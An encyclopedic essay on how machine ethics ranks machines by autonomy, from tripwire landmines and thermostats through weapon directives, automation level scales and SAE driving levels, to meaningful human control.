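# Levels of machine autonomy in machine ethics

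## What machine ethics means by autonomy

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can make machines behave ethically or reason about ethics. It concerns the conduct of the machine itself, unlike the older field of computer ethics, which concerns what people ought to do with their computers. In the essay collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. In the second case, the users are responsible for ensuring that the machine is not put to bad use.

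Writers on machine ethics often rank machines by autonomy, which is roughly a machine's capacity to act without a person controlling it at the time. The rankings range from devices as simple as a landmine to superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An autonomy scale is any such ranking by one or more factors that are supposed to make up autonomy.

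The scope of machine ethics is unsettled. In the article *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) want machines to behave acceptably toward their users and perhaps toward other machines. Product safety might count under that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. More ambitious definitions require a machine to weigh the values of different people and explain its reasoning. The strongest requires the machine to be a moral agent in its own right, and may not describe any machine that exists yet. One way to handle this ambiguity is to rank machines from the modest cases to the ambitious ones, without deciding where ethics proper begins.

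The case for ranking machines by autonomy is that they need more safeguards of their own when people no longer supervise them. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) begins with driverless trains, which it calls "ethically oblivious" because, if one ran out of control toward a fork, its software would not register who was standing on either track. An autonomous system that does harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, though its designers may be, but people can still be hurt. The designers cannot always predict what the system will do, since hundreds of engineers at different companies may have built its parts. Once a machine works away from its makers and owners, in situations they did not foresee, the remaining safeguards have to be in the machine. Rosalind Picard, head of affective computing at the MIT Media Lab, makes much the same point in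 the lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong*: the more freedom a machine has, the more it needs moral standards.

Allen gives an example from his own experience. He drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried it at a fuel pump near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged his account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from home and there was no trail of purchases leading there. He phoned the company, and a human agent listened to his explanation and removed the flag. The stakes were low, but the computer had acted alone, and Allen could reach a person by phone to correct it. Allen and his co-authors go on to ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they love a life-saving operation.

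The argument has a gap, though, because how well a machine needs to behave depends on how much harm it can do as well as on how long people leave it alone. A robotic vacuum cleaner works unsupervised for hours but needs hardly any ethics, because it can do little harm. So a machine's level of autonomy doesn't determine how dangerous it is, even if the two often rise together.

### Three senses of the word

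"Autonomy" has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments go wrong when a writer slides from one to another.

In the first, operational sense, a machine is autonomous if it can act without a person controlling it at the time. A clockwork mouse has a little of this autonomy because, once wound up and released, it runs by itself until the spring gives out, whereas a puppet moves only as the puppeteer moves it. Roboticists use the word in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI explains, and treat autonomy as a matter of degree and as relative to human control. Whether the machine has wants or reasons is irrelevant. The word has this sense wherever it appears in this report without a qualifier.

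In a second sense, a machine is autonomous if it has an agenda of its own. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, find this idea in some widely cited definitions from AI research. Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1996 that an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". For Luck and d'Inverno, writing in 1995, such an agent has goals that come from within and not from other agents. The clearest example, an artificial superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge radically from those of humankind, is still fictional. Wheeler considers it in *Autonomy*, a philosopher's chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI. Hooker and Kim also describe a caregiver robot that puts its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner, but this robot fits the definitions badly, because somebody gave it the goal of making dinner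 and it chose only the means. Machines like this are probably a much more common worry than machines with goals of their own.

A machine can be autonomous in either of the first two senses without being autonomous in the other. The clockwork mouse runs unsupervised but has no goals of its own, and a machine that does have its own goals might be kept under guard for as long as it exists.

The third sense, Kantian autonomy, comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant and means governing oneself by principles one can rationally endorse. The argument, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) presents it, is that a free will is not governed by anything outside itself but still needs some law to guide its decisions, so it has to give itself the law. Because that law cannot take its content from anyone's desires or circumstances,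 it must hold for everybody. Suppose a woman could get out of an awkward conversation with a lie. She acts autonomously in Kant's sense if she tells the truth because she could not accept a world in which everyone lied whenever it was convenient.

Doing as one likes is not autonomy in this sense. Hooker and Kim compare it to a child saying that 2 + 2 is 5 and boasting that this is his autonomous choice. They argue that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical, which would be a very odd claim about autonomy in either of the other senses.

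Some people would rather keep the word "autonomy" for beings that can make their own ethical choices. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) proposes calling a self-driving car "independent" instead, because it follows pre-programmed traffic rules and does not deliberate on the moral weight of its actions. This description is a bit dated, since the cars also rely on networks that learn from data, though learning to recognise a pedestrian is not moral deliberation either. But engineers and armies already speak of autonomous vehicles and autonomous weapons, and it seems easier to write "Kantian autonomy" in full each time than to change how everyone else talks.

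### Control over one's own behaviour

Wheeler offers a single notion of autonomy that covers many of these senses. Autonomy is self-government, and he argues that for machines, to govern is to control, as the Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. An autonomous machine controls its own behaviour, or some relevant part of it, and lacks autonomy to the extent that outside forces control it.

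He calls this a first approximation and borrows some corrections from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An agent can be in control without controlling every cause. A footballer can't control the wind, but he can use it to bend a free kick into the goal, and the kick is still his. Someone can also control a self-controlling thing from outside, by arranging its surroundings so that it will predictably do what they want, without taking away its claim to autonomy. This second correction is important for machines, because someone who fences off a robot's workspace settles much of what the robot will do without touching its controls.

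Wheeler treats autonomy as a matter of degree, drawing on three aspects of control that the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden identified in 1996. One is how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Two initially identical machines may respond differently to the same situation because they have learned from different experiences.

Another aspect of autonomy is how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than coming from an outside designer. Wheeler illustrates this with Craig Reynolds's simulation of a flock of birds. Each bird followed three local rules, which amounted to keeping a little distance from its neighbours, staying near them, and matching their speed. The birds formed a flock and found their way round obstacles, although none of the rules described a flock. Slime moulds and certain chemical reactions also organise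 themselves, so self-organisation cannot be enough for autonomy.

Boden's remaining aspect is how far an agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them, as people do in conscious thought.

Wheeler treats these as the axes of an "autonomy space" in which every entity has a position, and entities higher on the axes are more autonomous. He doubts that even a high position would give an entity the full autonomy that fears about superintelligence presuppose. A fully autonomous agent would also have to form its own life plan and revise it in light of experience.

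A self-driving car has what Wheeler regards as a milder autonomy, in that people have ceded it some significant control within its domain. How much they have ceded can be hard to see from outside. In March 2018 (Wheeler's text has 2019, but the news reports he cites date from 2018), a self-driving Uber in autonomous mode, with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Wheeler's summary of the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, the software detected the woman six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car should brake hard, but no automatic emergency braking was available. The engineers had worried that such a system would react to false alarms, and Uber had switched off the one that came with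 the car so that it would not conflict with the self-driving system. The car was therefore in "autonomous mode" without having control over emergency braking.

"Control over one's own behaviour" also covers two different things, where the behaviour comes from (Boden's aspects) and who can intervene as it happens (ceding control). A system could learn, organise itself and revise its own workings while a supervisor remained able to switch it off, whereas the clockwork mouse does none of these things and has no supervisor.

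### Moral agents and responsibility

Wheeler does not think anyone can blame the car for the death in Tempe, because its grade of autonomy is too low for it to be a moral agent. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does.

Moral responsibility differs from merely having caused something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge that a person is morally responsible is roughly to credit them with certain powers and capacities and to see their behaviour as arising, in the right way, from the exercise of those powers and capacities. Praise and blame are responses to that judgement. A very young child can cause damage without having these capacities. An adult who has them might cause an explosion by flipping a switch, but there may be no ground for blaming her if she had no reason to expect it.

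Philosophers have long disputed what these capacities are. Many have thought that they include free will, and often consciousness as well, which would rule out machines if machines can have neither. Allen and his two co-authors disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they agreed that engineers can work on acceptable behaviour without settling the matter. The term artificial moral agent therefore refers to a machine built to make moral decisions and act on them, whether or not it is a moral agent in the full sense. James Moor's categories of ethical agent, which form a scale of their own, distinguish the cases in between.

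Moral agents also differ from moral patients, which are beings that others can wrong because harm to them matters. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI, responsibility implies autonomy but not the reverse, so a machine may have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any question of its own responsibility.

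### What a scale can express

An autonomy scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks cases without fixing the distance between them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which is also ordinal, ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. The step from corundum at 9 to diamond at 10 is far larger in measured hardness than the step from topaz at 8 to corundum. Similarly, a machine at level 4 of an autonomy scale is not twice as autonomous as one at level 2, and the average level of a fleet of machines is meaningless.

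Responsibility is hard to place on such a scale because people tend to treat it as a threshold. Philosophers of human autonomy distinguish basic autonomy, the minimum for being a responsible person who can speak for herself, from an ideal that perhaps nobody attains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults. A ranking of machines could include many levels below that minimum, and the numbers would not show where it lies.

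A scale of autonomy that tracks a single factor can compare any two machines. If it tracks several, the order is certain only if one machine scores at least as high as the other on every factor and higher on at least one. When each machine scores higher on some factor, the ranking depends on how someone chooses to weight the factors as well as on the machines. Wheeler's rule for his autonomy space does not rank such pairs.

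Three factors recur in the scales of autonomy used in machine ethics. The first is which parts of a decision a person makes and which the machine makes. The second is how complex the machine's decisions are, meaning how much it must take in and work out to choose. The third is how closely the machine resembles the human moral mind, which can recognise moral reasons and act on them.

The same machine can rank high on one of these and low on another. The landmine goes off without human control, but it does almost nothing that could be called a decision. A diagnostic program might draw on thousands of patient records and still need a doctor's approval for every recommendation. In March 2016, Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. It chose all its own moves in a very complicated game, but none of them required a moral judgement.

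## The landmine as the lowest case

Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, calls the landmine fully autonomous, though it is about as simple as a weapon can be. He wanted to classify military robots by how far they manage themselves, but there was no agreed definition of autonomy. More than a hundred people from many disciplines had discussed the word's meaning at a research meeting in Groningen in 2011. They kept returning to terms like "independence", "internal goal" and "intention", but did not settle on a definition. Hellström therefore applied Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent to the mine.

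### Franklin and Graesser's definition

The definition has five parts, and Franklin and Graesser themselves noticed that a thermostat satisfies all of them. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools, the strip closes a circuit and the heating comes on. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. The table applies each part of the definition to this thermostat and to a mine with a tripwire.

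| Part of the definition | Thermostat | Tripwire mine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "situated within and a part of an environment" | Hangs on the wall of the room it heats | Sits on the ground where people walk |
| "senses that environment" | The strip bends with the temperature | The trigger registers a pull on the wire |
| "acts on it, over time" | Switches the heating on and off all winter | May wait for years, then explodes once |
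| "in pursuit of its own agenda" | Keeps the room near a set temperature | Explodes when something pulls the wire |
| "so as to effect what it senses in the future" | The room warms, which bends the strip back | The explosion destroys the trigger |

Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an autonomous agent, at the low end of a range with humans and some animals at the top. They wanted to exclude ordinary software, such as a payroll program. A payroll program takes in data and produces payments, but the payments do not normally change the data it reads next, and it runs once and then stops until someone restarts it.

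The mine has some of the same trouble as the payroll program. Hellström argues that exploding certainly affects what the mine will sense in the future, but this is true only because the mine will never sense anything again. Each action a thermostat takes changes the temperature that guides its next action, whereas the mine has no next action. Someone who read the definition strictly could reject Hellström's conclusion for this reason alone.

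This does little to weaken his general point, though. If the explosive were replaced with a gun that reloads and fires whenever something pulls the wire, the device would act repeatedly and alter what it senses later. If the thermostat meets the whole definition, this device would too, without being noticeably more intelligent than the mine.

### Whose agenda is it?

A more common objection is that the mine has no agenda of its own and merely carries out its maker's wish that it explode under an enemy. Hellström anticipates this and answers that "own agenda" is hard to define without relying on ideas like free will, which are also drawn from the human case.

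The reply only partly succeeds. It shows that anyone who makes the objection must explain what "own" means. But Hellström's argument also depends on the mine having an agenda of its own, so if the phrase has no clear meaning, he can't claim that it applies to the mine.

One can also define the phrase without mentioning free will, by using two of Boden's aspects of control: how far experience has shaped a system's mechanisms, and how far those mechanisms arose inside it. An engineer could investigate both. A spam filter that has learned from its user's mail has a little of the first. The mine has neither, because somebody else built in its rule for exploding and the rule never changes.

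On that reading the mine fails, but so does the thermostat, because the householder chooses its set temperature. Since Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat, they presumably meant something weaker, perhaps only that the device contains whatever it needs to produce its response and nobody has to prompt it at the time. The mine also meets that condition, so it is hard to find a reading of "own agenda" that includes the thermostat but excludes the mine.

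Something can meet the definition and still be at the low end of the range, so the word "fully" needs separate support. The mine counts as fully autonomous because no person has any part in what it does once a soldier has armed it and walked away (the human is "out of the loop", in military terms). An armed drone with a remote operator is far more sophisticated but less autonomous in this respect, because the operator still controls the firing.

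Hellström takes the mine's full autonomy to show that independence by itself is of limited interest. He adds a second concept, autonomous power, for how much an agent can do on its own, and the mine has very little of it.

### Selecting a target

Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, denies that a tripwire mine has autonomy in the functions that matter. He thinks of weapon autonomy in terms of which steps in an attack people hand over to a machine. The critical steps are selecting a target and attacking it. He argues that a tripwire mine, which is only ever off or on, doesn't select anyone and so cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

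Sauer's argument must rest on target selection rather than the number of states, since even the most sophisticated missile either fires or doesn't. His own example of a mine that does select targets shows how unclear the idea of selection is. The PARM, a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War, stands to the side of a vehicle's path, with a thin fibre-optic cable lying across the path. A sensor measures how much light gets through the cable. A car can drive over the cable safely, but a tank squeezes it hard enough to set off the mine, which fires a warhead into the tank's vulnerable side. Sauer says that anti-tank mines with sensors for selecting targets do have autonomy, though of a crude kind.

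But the PARM's cable is not very different from a tripwire, which also has a threshold and won't go off when a leaf falls on it. The PARM's threshold roughly separates the vehicles its users want to hit from those they don't, whereas a tripwire responds to a child much as it does to a soldier. The PARM can still hit the wrong vehicle. In Sauer's example, a pebble stuck in the tyre of a heavy civilian truck might press hard enough on one spot of the cable to trigger the mine.

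So "selection" in Sauer's sense seems to depend on how well the machine's sensor sorts things the way its users would. This is worth knowing about a weapon, but it comes in degrees and gives no clear point at which selection begins.

The official definitions also depend on the word "select". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it can attack without the operator's intervention. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only what an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on the aircraft that a pilot chose.

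Whether a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon depends partly on whether a tripwire can "identify" the person who walks into it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think that the usual definition covers many weapons that have existed for decades, "even landmines". Sauer also uses selection and engagement as criteria but excludes the tripwire mine. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a sentry gun that selects and engages any moving object within an area. If firing at whatever moves counts as selecting targets, then exploding at whatever pulls a wire nearly does too.

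The gun has to locate something and aim at it, while the mine just waits for the victim to arrive. But Sauer can't use this difference to separate the two kinds of mine, because the PARM doesn't search for anything either after its crew points it at a stretch of ground and leaves.

### How Directive 3000.09 treats mines

The directive excludes mines, along with unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already excluded mines.

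The exclusion doesn't show whether mines meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the same list includes both cyberspace capabilities that it describes as autonomous and unarmed platforms, which are not weapons at all. Because of the exclusion, mines don't need the approval from senior officials that the directive normally requires for autonomous weapons. Officials give this approval before a weapon's formal development and again before anyone fields it, with some exceptions, such as certain supervised systems for defending bases and ships.

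The 2023 text may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and have it reviewed annually after that. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks an update is enough, though he notes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

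### Autonomy as a sliding scale

Lundgren and Wood think the usual definition is too broad for most purposes. Taken literally, it covers combat dogs and even human soldiers, who can select and engage targets without further input. It could also cover a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. And because it refers to what a weapon "can" do, it excludes a weapon that has temporarily broken down. They report that a UN expert group agreed on a similar definition for lethal weapons in 2026, and they think it is also too broad.

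Their own definition starts with a machine-based weapon that, if it is working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A narrower definition can add details, for example whether the weapon targets people or objects, which functions are autonomous, and at what level. Because no clear technical line separates automated from autonomous systems, they recommend a sliding scale from merely mechanical devices to full moral agents.

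A tripwire mine would presumably be close to the mechanical end of the scale. Ranking it by level is a sensible way to avoid the dispute over whether it is "really" autonomous, but most of the work still lies in explaining the levels. Lundgren and Wood write "autonomy of level n" into their definition and leave that explanation to the user.

The scale is also in some tension with their view that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a philosophically, ethically or legally relevant sense. The top of the scale is for beings that do make such decisions. If no amount of improvement in executing processes adds up to a decision, there is a gap somewhere below the top that a machine could not cross.

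### Two more sophisticated mines

Naval mines can use sensors to distinguish between ships. Suppose a navy lays a mine that compares the sound of each passing ship with stored recordings and explodes only under one class of destroyer. The crew chose the class, but the Department of Defense does not count this as selection by an operator, because a "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla but not a type of vessel. The mine therefore selects the individual ship, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the definition, even though the directive does not apply to it. The directive would apply to a missile that used the same sensors and software to search for destroyers by itself.

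This mine ranks higher on the scale than the tripwire because it distinguishes between things that a tripwire would treat alike, and does so without additional human help.

A networked mine is harder to classify. Sauer imagines a successor to the PARM that soldiers can switch on and off remotely through an encrypted network. It keeps the fibre-optic cable and adds a heat-sensitive camera, a microphone and a machine-learning model. If its target is the Russian T-72 tank, it fires only when something matches a T-72's weight, appearance, heat, exhaust and sound.

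This mine is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, since it can select and attack a tank without further human input, though the directive's exclusion of mines presumably covers it too. It does much more to sort targets itself than a tripwire mine does. It also leaves people with more control, because they can switch it off from a distance when refugees approach or their own tanks need to get through, which nobody can do with a tripwire mine. A single scale of autonomy does not settle which difference counts for more, and so which mine is more autonomous.

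The mine's level of autonomy depends partly on its circumstances, so it can change while the mine is in the field. Sauer asks whether such a mine should disable itself if it loses its connection. If it doesn't, a cut cable or a jammed signal leaves it as far beyond human control as the tripwire mine, even though its sensors and software haven't changed.

### Why so simple a machine is troubling

The soldier who lays a tripwire mine decides where it goes and what will set it off, but he doesn't decide who will be killed or when, as a sniper does. An artillery crew may not know who is standing where the shell will land, but they know when they are firing, and they can hold their fire if someone tells them that a school bus has just arrived. The soldier gives up that chance when he leaves the mine, which may go off decades later.

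People often object to autonomous weapons because a machine would decide who lives and who dies. A tripwire mine hardly decides anything, and the problem is instead that no human or machine considers whether this particular victim should be killed.

One could reply that the soldier did decide, since he meant to kill whoever came that way. That reply may be defensible for a fenced and marked minefield at the front while the battle lasts, because almost anyone who enters will be an enemy combatant. But the mine still works after the reasons for laying it have gone. A year after the armistice, a farmer may pull the wire, and the mine will explode as it would have for an infantryman. This usually leaves no responsibility gap (harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible), because the people who laid the mine knew how it worked.

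The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. According to Sauer, 164 countries prohibited them as of October 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn from the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The ban does not cover a charge that a soldier sets off by hand while watching the target. This fits the explanation above, because a person decides who will be hit and when, even if the explosive is identical. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count by campaigners for the ban, recorded more than 6,000 people killed or injured in 2024 by mines and other explosives left over from war, the great majority of them civilians.

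If the tripwire mine is troubling because it cannot discriminate and nobody can call it off, a more sophisticated mine might be less so. Sauer argues this about anti-tank mines. The old PARM is already legal and already picks its own targets, so he sees no ethical loss in replacing it with one that is less likely to hit a truck and that soldiers can deactivate when the war is over. But he also sees new risks. The recognition software would raise some false alarms, and someone would have to decide whether a rate of one in a million or one in ten million was acceptable. An enemy might also learn to fool the camera into mistaking a minivan for a tank, which is one reason to keep the old cable as a check.

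The argument is fairly persuasive for tanks, which are heavy, loud and hot, and don't look much like anything else on the road. It would be much weaker for a mine meant to recognise enemy soldiers. Lundgren and Wood point out that machines are generally better at identifying vehicles and equipment than at judging whether a person is a combatant. A surrendering soldier may weigh the same, wear the same uniform and give off the same heat as an attacking one.

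## How decisions are divided between people and machines

Many scales of autonomy rank a machine by how decisions are divided between people and the machine, and ignore how well it sorts things. Sauer's networked mine, for example, sorts targets better than a tripwire does, but soldiers can also switch it off from a distance.

Most scales of machine autonomy owe something to the ten levels that *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out for remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Such a vehicle carries cameras and a mechanical arm, and its operator often has to work through cloudy water and a delayed signal, so it helps if a computer can take over for short stretches. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT programmed an arm to unscrew a nut. The operator decided which nut to remove and placed the gripper on it. The computer then worked out how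 many turns the nut needed by giving it half a turn, tugging, and repeating this until the nut came free, when it returned control to the operator.

People usually cite the version of the ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
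| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

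If a distracted supervisor does nothing, the action is delayed at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

From level 7 upwards, the computer makes the whole decision every time, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. Ranking these differences is still useful, because someone who hears about one bad action may be able to prevent the next. But the ten levels therefore measure more than one quantity, even though they look like a single scale.

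### One machine at several levels

The ten levels mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and his co-authors point out that a machine can also take over the work that comes before the choice. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

Imagine a triage system in a hospital emergency department, which helps a nurse decide who should see a doctor first.

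| Function | What happens | Degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | The system reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level every minute | High |
| Analysing it | The system combines the readings into a risk score | High |
| Selecting a decision | The system suggests a place in the queue, and the nurse accepts or changes it | Level 4 |
| Carrying it out | The nurse takes the patient to a bed | Level 1 |

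The system's analysis can strongly influence the nurse's decision before she makes it. A rating based only on the decision step would miss this influence, placing the system at level 4 and treating the nurse as in charge. Suppose a man arrives with chest pain but normal readings. His score is low, and the system suggests that he wait. The nurse can overrule it, but she has eleven other patients and her screen shows the score without the reasons for it.

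*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of military software that labels approaching craft as friendly or hostile. The software does not fire weapons, but its labels might well lead people further down the chain of command to use force.

The division can also change from minute to minute. During an airliner's descent, the flight computer may manage the whole path, or it may steer left and right while the pilot sets the altitudes. The crew can switch between these arrangements as air traffic control sends new instructions. A level of autonomy therefore describes one function of a machine at one time. Giving the whole machine a single level is convenient, but it sometimes hides the function that matters most.

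### In, on and out of the loop

Armies and engineers often use a coarser scale with three positions. A human is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can only supervise and veto, and out of the loop if they have no role once the machine has started.

Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, describes a similar set of arrangements for unmanned vehicles in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). Under direct control, a person operates the vehicle. Under "management by consent", the system makes a decision and waits for the operator to approve it, so the human is in the loop. Under "management by exemption", the system starts to act on its decision but the operator can override it, so the human is on the loop.

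On the ten-level scale, the human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 is harder to classify because the person learns of each action only afterwards. They cannot veto that action, but if the machine acts repeatedly, they can stop it from continuing. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether such a machine has a human on the loop.

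Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, describes five levels of human control over weapons in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). At level 1, a person deliberates about the target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at level 5 the program attacks without human involvement.

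Sharkey wants more than a human in the loop. He rejects level 3, where a person approves every attack, because people tend to accept what a computer shows them. Even at level 1, he wants the commander to know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and be able to call it off quickly.

The best-known scale for driving is standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving, perhaps with help from warnings or emergency braking. At level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the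 car still drives itself only in certain conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. At level 5, it can drive wherever a competent human could.

Levels 4 and 5 divide decisions in the same way and differ only in where the car can go. A driverless shuttle on a university campus therefore ranks above a level 3 car doing a much harder task on a motorway.

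The SAE grades a car by how its manufacturer designed it to divide the driving with a person, which may differ from how they divide it on a given trip. A prototype can count as level 4 while a safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over, as in the Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

### Who takes a moral decision?

All these scales assume that a supervisor, a machine, or some combination of the two makes decisions. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) focuses on moral decisions and describes four ways to make them.

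Under human control, a person or group is responsible for the decision. Dignum includes both the autopilot, which a human supervises, and the "guardian angel", a system that supervises the human, such as a car that brakes when its driver fails to. She calls all of this human-in-the-loop control, although in this report's terms the autopilot's supervisor is on the loop. None of the ten levels describes a machine that holds a veto over the human, as the guardian angel does.

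Under regulation, people build the surroundings so that the machine never faces the dilemma. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. A fenced railway line is a simpler case, because the train doesn't need a rule for choosing whom to hit if nobody can get onto the track. The people who paid for the fence have already made the relevant decision for every train.

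The third possibility is to leave the decision to an artificial moral agent, and the last is to leave it to chance. Dignum reports the view that when a machine must choose between two wrongs, an elegant solution is to make no deliberate choice. But somebody has to decide which cases to leave to chance. A programmer who lets a car choose at random between hitting one person and hitting five has made a moral decision, and probably a bad one.

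These four arrangements don't form a ranking. A vehicle on a smart highway may be highly autonomous in the operational sense, because it has no driver, and still have no moral decisions to make. The ten levels would not show this, since they do not distinguish moral decisions from decisions about how many times to turn a nut.

### The guided torpedo

Fences and lotteries both depend on decisions that people made beforehand, and it isn't obvious how much such decisions should count. Van Diggelen and his co-authors test this with the example of a guided torpedo. Suppose a submarine captain identifies an enemy frigate, decides to sink it and fires a torpedo that homes in on the ship by sonar. Some torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can still steer them, but this one does not.

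A weapon's level of autonomy can depend on whether the classification includes the decision to launch it. If a captain sees a frigate and fires a torpedo at it, nobody has any part in what the torpedo does after launch. Classified from launch onwards, the torpedo is at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the level with the least human control. If the classification includes the captain's decision, the same torpedo can be at level 1 of Sharkey's scale, the level with the most human control, because a person deliberated about this target before attacking it.

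Van Diggelen and colleagues side with the second description. They think we probably wouldn't say that the torpedo makes moral decisions, since humans made the decision before it left the ship and it only carries that decision out. This seems right. If decisions stopped counting once a weapon was on its way, we would have to accept the absurd conclusion that a rifle bullet is out of human control as soon as it leaves the barrel.

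But earlier human decisions can't all count in full. People designed every machine, so if any earlier decision were enough to make a later one theirs, no machine would have a share in any decision.

The same chapter adds two cases to show where the difficulty begins. One is a naval mine that, like the earlier destroyer mine, responds to a ship's acoustic signature. The other is an unmanned surface vessel with orders to neutralise any craft it classifies as a threat. The chapter describes a spectrum, with no clear boundary, between a machine that carries out a moral decision and one that makes it. Experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

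Freedom of interpretation distinguishes the vessel from the torpedo quite well. The target "that frigate" leaves little to interpret, whereas two trained officers might disagree about what counts as "a threat". The criterion works less well for the mine. If the mine's target signature is precise, it has hardly more freedom than the torpedo, yet the human share of the decision still seems smaller because much more time may pass before the mine detonates. The torpedo arrives within minutes, when the facts that led the captain to fire are probably still true. The mine may lie in place for months, and by then a ship that matches the signature could be carrying prisoners or flying a white flag.

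A human decision made in advance seems to count for more when it specifies a particular target, when the machine has little to interpret, and when there is little time for the facts to change. These conditions are all matters of degree, which is presumably why the boundary between human and machine decisions is hard to draw.

People can make every decision, leaving none to machines, and still have little control over the result. Ito mentions Austria's 1849 attack on Venice with unmanned balloons that carried explosives. People made all the decisions, but after launch the wind determined where the bombs went.

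### What "meaningful human control" adds

In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The phrase suggests that some human control is not meaningful, and later researchers have tried to explain what such control lacks. Van Diggelen and his co-authors define meaningful human control as an arrangement in which humans can make all the moral decisions and machines make none, although machines may carry out moral decisions that humans have already made. They count a decision as moral if it affects human values such as safety or privacy.

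On this account, a person is able to decide only if she has enough time and information and understands the situation. An officer with two seconds and a blurred picture may have the final say, but she is not in meaningful control. The ten levels do not reflect this difference, because the machine is at level 5 whether the approval is hurried or careful.

The account also includes decisions made in advance, which it calls prior control, as well as "realtime" control, which a person exercises when the moral problem arises. For example, if a surveillance drone may come across civilians, a commander could forbid it before take-off to fly low over them, or an operator could watch the pictures and raise the drone when civilians appear. The commander has more time to think than the operator, who may have to decide in a hurry, but does not know who will be there. The chapter recommends making as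 many of the moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for last-minute changes.

Meaningful human control depends on how and where a machine is used as well as on the machine itself, so a new level on a scale of automation could not capture it. Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can fire without human approval. Crews use that mode only on open water against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Beside a busy harbour, targets would be harder to identify and debris could do more harm, although the gun's level of automation would be the same.

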